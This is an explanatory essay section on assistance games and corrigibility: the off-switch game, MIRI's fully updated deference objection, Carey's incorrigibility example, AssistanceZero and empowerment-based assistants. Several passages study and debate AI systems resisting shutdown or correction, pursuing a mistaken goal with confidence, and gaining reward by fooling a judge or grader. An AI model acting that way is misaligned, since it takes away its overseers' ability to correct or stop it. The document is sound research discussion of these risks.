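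*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by vigji from December 2026, tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small replication on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always make a model favour its grader. Developers who want an assistant will have to test what each model has learned to pursue.

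## Do the objections defeat assistance, and can it be made to work?

Most critics discuss assistance games in general, not the 2020 paper. Their main objection is about safety. CHAI hoped that a machine unsure of what people want would let them switch it off, but critics replied that the machine would lose this willingness as it learned. This objection is consistent with the claim that an ideal assistive agent does at least as well as a reward learner.

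### The off-switch game

The CIRL team made the hopeful case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the problem, the human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human decide.

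A human who never errs allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as acting (E[U]) or switching off (0). If U is 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so waiting is better than acting if e is below 40%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if e is below 5%. In this example, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

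### Fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, based its objection on this loss of deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents the loss as an obstacle to using a machine's moral uncertainty to make the machine accept correction.

Scott Alexander's explanation on Astral Codex Ten uses a machine with three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine rules out blue paperclips, which leaves two theories at 50% each. Suppose the right product is worth 100 if the machine makes it, the wrong one is worth 0, and people working without the machine would achieve 60.

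| The machine's next step | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick one product and make it | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Let people switch it off and carry on without it | 60 |
| Stay on, find out what they want, then make it | 100, minus the cost of finding out |

The argument for deference omits the option in the last row, and shutdown is the best of the options that remain. MIRI argues that the machine can learn from the programmer's lunge for the switch without letting the programmer reach it. Since the machine can predict that it will learn more later, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

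Designers couldn't prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn what people want by watching them, because that belief would remove its reason to defer. The machine defers because it expects people to do what is good by their own standards, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence of those standards. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the machine would maximise the average of its remaining theories.

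If one of the three theories is true, staying on is good for people, who get nearly 100 instead of 60. The danger is that all of them are false. In Alexander's sketch, the machine never considers that people might not want paperclips. It plans to fill the universe with them in humanity's favourite colour, asks what that colour is, correctly learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

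Stuart Russell replied in the same post that this outcome requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips. If the prior excluded people's exact preferences but included preferences that were 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. He also noted that staying on to observe is an action, and people might object to it if, for example, the machine was blocking a railway line. A machine unsure whether people would object would have a reason to let them decide whether it stays on.

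Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected that any learning rule people can currently write down would leave the machine with goals far from human ones. Alexander thought the disagreement depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing could correct.

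Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that people would have no need to stop a machine built on a perfect rule, and would be unable to stop it if the rule contained a mistake. The objection succeeds on this point, because uncertainty about the reward can make a machine cautious while it learns but is not an independent safeguard against a mistake in how it learns.

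Rohin Shah accepted that an assistive agent might refuse to be switched off, and thought this was fine. Parents who want the best for a toddler would not grant its angry wish that they were dead. He also didn't mind that the agent would eventually pursue a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect to write the wrong one, but an assistive agent would gather a great deal of evidence first. If it had billions of years, a thousand-year delay would use up about a millionth of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it gained one bit of information with more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

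Shah limited this defence to agents with exactly the right human model and set of possible rewards, and said nobody knows how to specify either. He also conceded that the safety margin might be narrow, since a small error in the human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward and then to catastrophe. He wasn't sure the margin was that narrow, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. If a narrow margin had been the only problem, he would still have wanted a large part of the field to work on assistance games.

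### Confidence in the wrong goal

CHAI had already made a similar concession. In the 2020 progress report, Russell called the off-switch result a partial solution, because a machine with a wrong prior can come to believe it knows human preferences perfectly and "can still resist shutdown". The report also described some misspecification as more or less inevitable when machines learn preferences from people's physical behaviour.

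A wrong human model can have the same effect even when the prior includes the truth. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that Alice prefers white bread and 50% that she prefers brown. She prefers brown, but it is on the top shelf, so she takes white on 60% of mornings. The robot's model ignores the shelf and assumes that people take their preferred loaf 80% of the time. Each white loaf she takes multiplies the odds that she prefers white by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each brown loaf divides them by 4.

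After ten mornings, with six white loaves and four brown, the odds that Alice prefers white are 4² = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. After 50 mornings at the same rate, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If Alice then says she prefers brown, and the model assumes that people report their preferences correctly 90% of the time, the odds fall only to about 117,000 to 1.

With a better model, the robot would reach the right answer from the same evidence. If it knew that people who prefer brown take white 60% of the time, and that people who prefer white take it 95% of the time, it would be 99.6% sure after ten mornings that Alice prefers brown.

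This weakens Shah's argument about patience. A machine delays only if it expects new evidence to change its plans, and the robot with the wrong model has almost stopped expecting that.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how such an error can defeat an off switch. In Carey's game, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 to the human if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the machine values the risky action at 54 when θ is 1. The faulty machine prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so learning about θ doesn't change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of games the machine is faulty and θ is 1. These games contribute −2.5 to the human's average payoff, and no other game is worth more than 2, so the average is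 negative whatever the human does.

If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and then shutdown, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a correctly programmed machine may then shut down too. Carey, whose research MIRI supported, argued that obedience to shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified module, so that errors elsewhere wouldn't break it.

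*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will respond properly to shutdown requests under four conditions. Its observations must reveal the hidden parameter behind the human's choices, it must control whether it shuts down, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know everything else the human has observed. These conditions are hard to meet, and people most need to be able to shut an agent down when something has gone wrong.

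*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising one expected reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of environments, including ones where the agent can overwrite its own future rewards. It instead proposes a ranked list of separate rewards, in which the safety rewards always take priority over the task reward.

### People who are still learning what they want

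An assistance game normally assumes that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) drops this assumption. In its experiments, each of four options has its own hidden probability of giving a reward of 1. In each of 50 rounds, the human suggests an option, the robot chooses one, and only the human sees the reward. The robot has to infer which option is best from the suggestions of a human who is still learning this.

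The table shows how much the robot's help changed each simulated learner's total reward, both when the robot modeled the learner correctly and when it assumed the learner already knew the best option and made occasional mistakes.

| How the simulated person chooses | Right model | Assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
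| Repeats a choice after a reward, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong assumption, the robot's help was worse than no help for four of the five. For three of them, the robot's estimate of the rewards was worse after five suggestions than before it saw any.

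The error can reinforce itself. Suppose someone's first durian is bad, so they stop choosing durian. A robot that always serves their most frequent choice will never give them another. In a variant where the robot could choose before the human, the robot that modelled the person's learning first tried all the options so that the person could compare them. It then watched what they chose and settled on the best option.

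A simulated person who repeats rewarded choices and switches after failures learns poorly alone but is an excellent partner, because each suggestion reveals whether the last choice was rewarded. So the person who learns best alone doesn't necessarily make the best team with an assistant. Chan and colleagues did not test whether real people behave like any of the simple strategies they simulated.

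### AssistanceZero

Large assistance games are too hard to solve exactly, and earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues tried a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human can see the blueprint. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

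The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the blueprint mostly places blocks wrongly, so PPO learned to do almost nothing. After they adjusted the training, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building.

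Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move will lead to, but here that depends on the hidden blueprint and on the human. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
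- a probability for each type of block at every position in the finished house
- a prediction of the human's next action

The search uses the last two to simulate what would happen after each possible action, and the network learns from the results. Paired with the same simulated human as PPO, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well with the search switched off after training, so the network itself had learned the behaviour.

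AssistanceZero also needed a model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player assisting. They compared eight models with real players, who completed 25% of a house in three minutes and 95% in twenty. A model based on the usual assumption of noisy rationality completed 79% in three minutes and predicted individual actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but finished at most 71% in twenty minutes. The researchers chose a combination called piKL, which searches for good moves but favours those a person would probably make. It completed 26% in three minutes and 91% in twenty.

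They compared the resulting assistant with two others modelled on common ways of training AI. One had learned to predict human building actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts code. The other had extra training to imitate the expert assistant, like the supervised stage that precedes RLHF. When working with the piKL human, these two built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%.

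Real participants each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness out of 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

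This is strong evidence that a large assistance game can be solved well enough to help people. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, because the study had no full RLHF baseline. The researchers said they left it out because annotators would struggle to judge single actions, such as a step to the left. The imitation baseline was also trained on only about nine sessions of expert help.

The experiment also does not test the objection about wrong priors. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and every goal was a blueprint with an exact score.

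Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same with chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user, though it could still get one by fooling the judge.

### Guarantees for simpler games

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its policy is close to the best possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved such a result for a simpler game that restarts every round. In each round, the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both see the reward. Even this game has 10³⁰ pairs of policies when each player has ten actions and θ has 20 possible values.

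Their method relies on diminishing returns. Each response the assistant learns gives the human another way to get what they want, but adds less when the assistant already knows many. This lets the human and assistant efficiently approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve many problems that seem hard.

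Halving the average shortfall from that 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the human and assistant agree on a code beforehand. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a particular algorithm, which real people won't do. It assumes the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover people whose wishes change in response to the assistant. Long tasks with a single goal remain an open problem.

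Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied games in which one human action can reveal the goal. In the block-building task, their robot models a person who predicts how a simpler robot would respond. The simpler robot expects people to act as if they were alone. The modeled person puts a block at the side only if they want one shape, and on top only if they want the other.

They prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. But the proof assumes perfectly rational players. If the robot in their example starts out 99% sure of the second shape, and the simpler robot's rationality is set to 1, someone who wants that shape gains only about 0.017 points by signalling correctly, compared with 1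 point for a correct block. The robot can be confident about the signal only if it assumes that people notice such a small difference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control even if its human model is inaccurate. That is true for someone who wants the first shape, but someone who wants the second and casually starts at the side, which is also a correct move, will now get the wrong shape.

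### Helping without inferring a reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids θ. Its assistant tries to increase the human's empowerment, measured as the mutual information between the human's current action and later states of the world. Suppose a person has two equally likely actions, but a blocked door makes both lead to the same place. Their empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant clears the door so that each action reliably leads somewhere different, it rises to 1 bit.

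The researchers tested this in the cooking game Overcooked with a simulated human. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped kitchen, inferring the reward worked much worse than acting at random, which shows how harmful a bad guess about someone's goal can be. But this result came from one inference method, not a solved assistance game, and no real people took part.

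Empowerment also replaces the risk of inferring the wrong goal with the risk that a fixed goal is wrong. People often want things that reduce their options. The paper's own example is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only maximised the family's options might try to prevent them from having the child.
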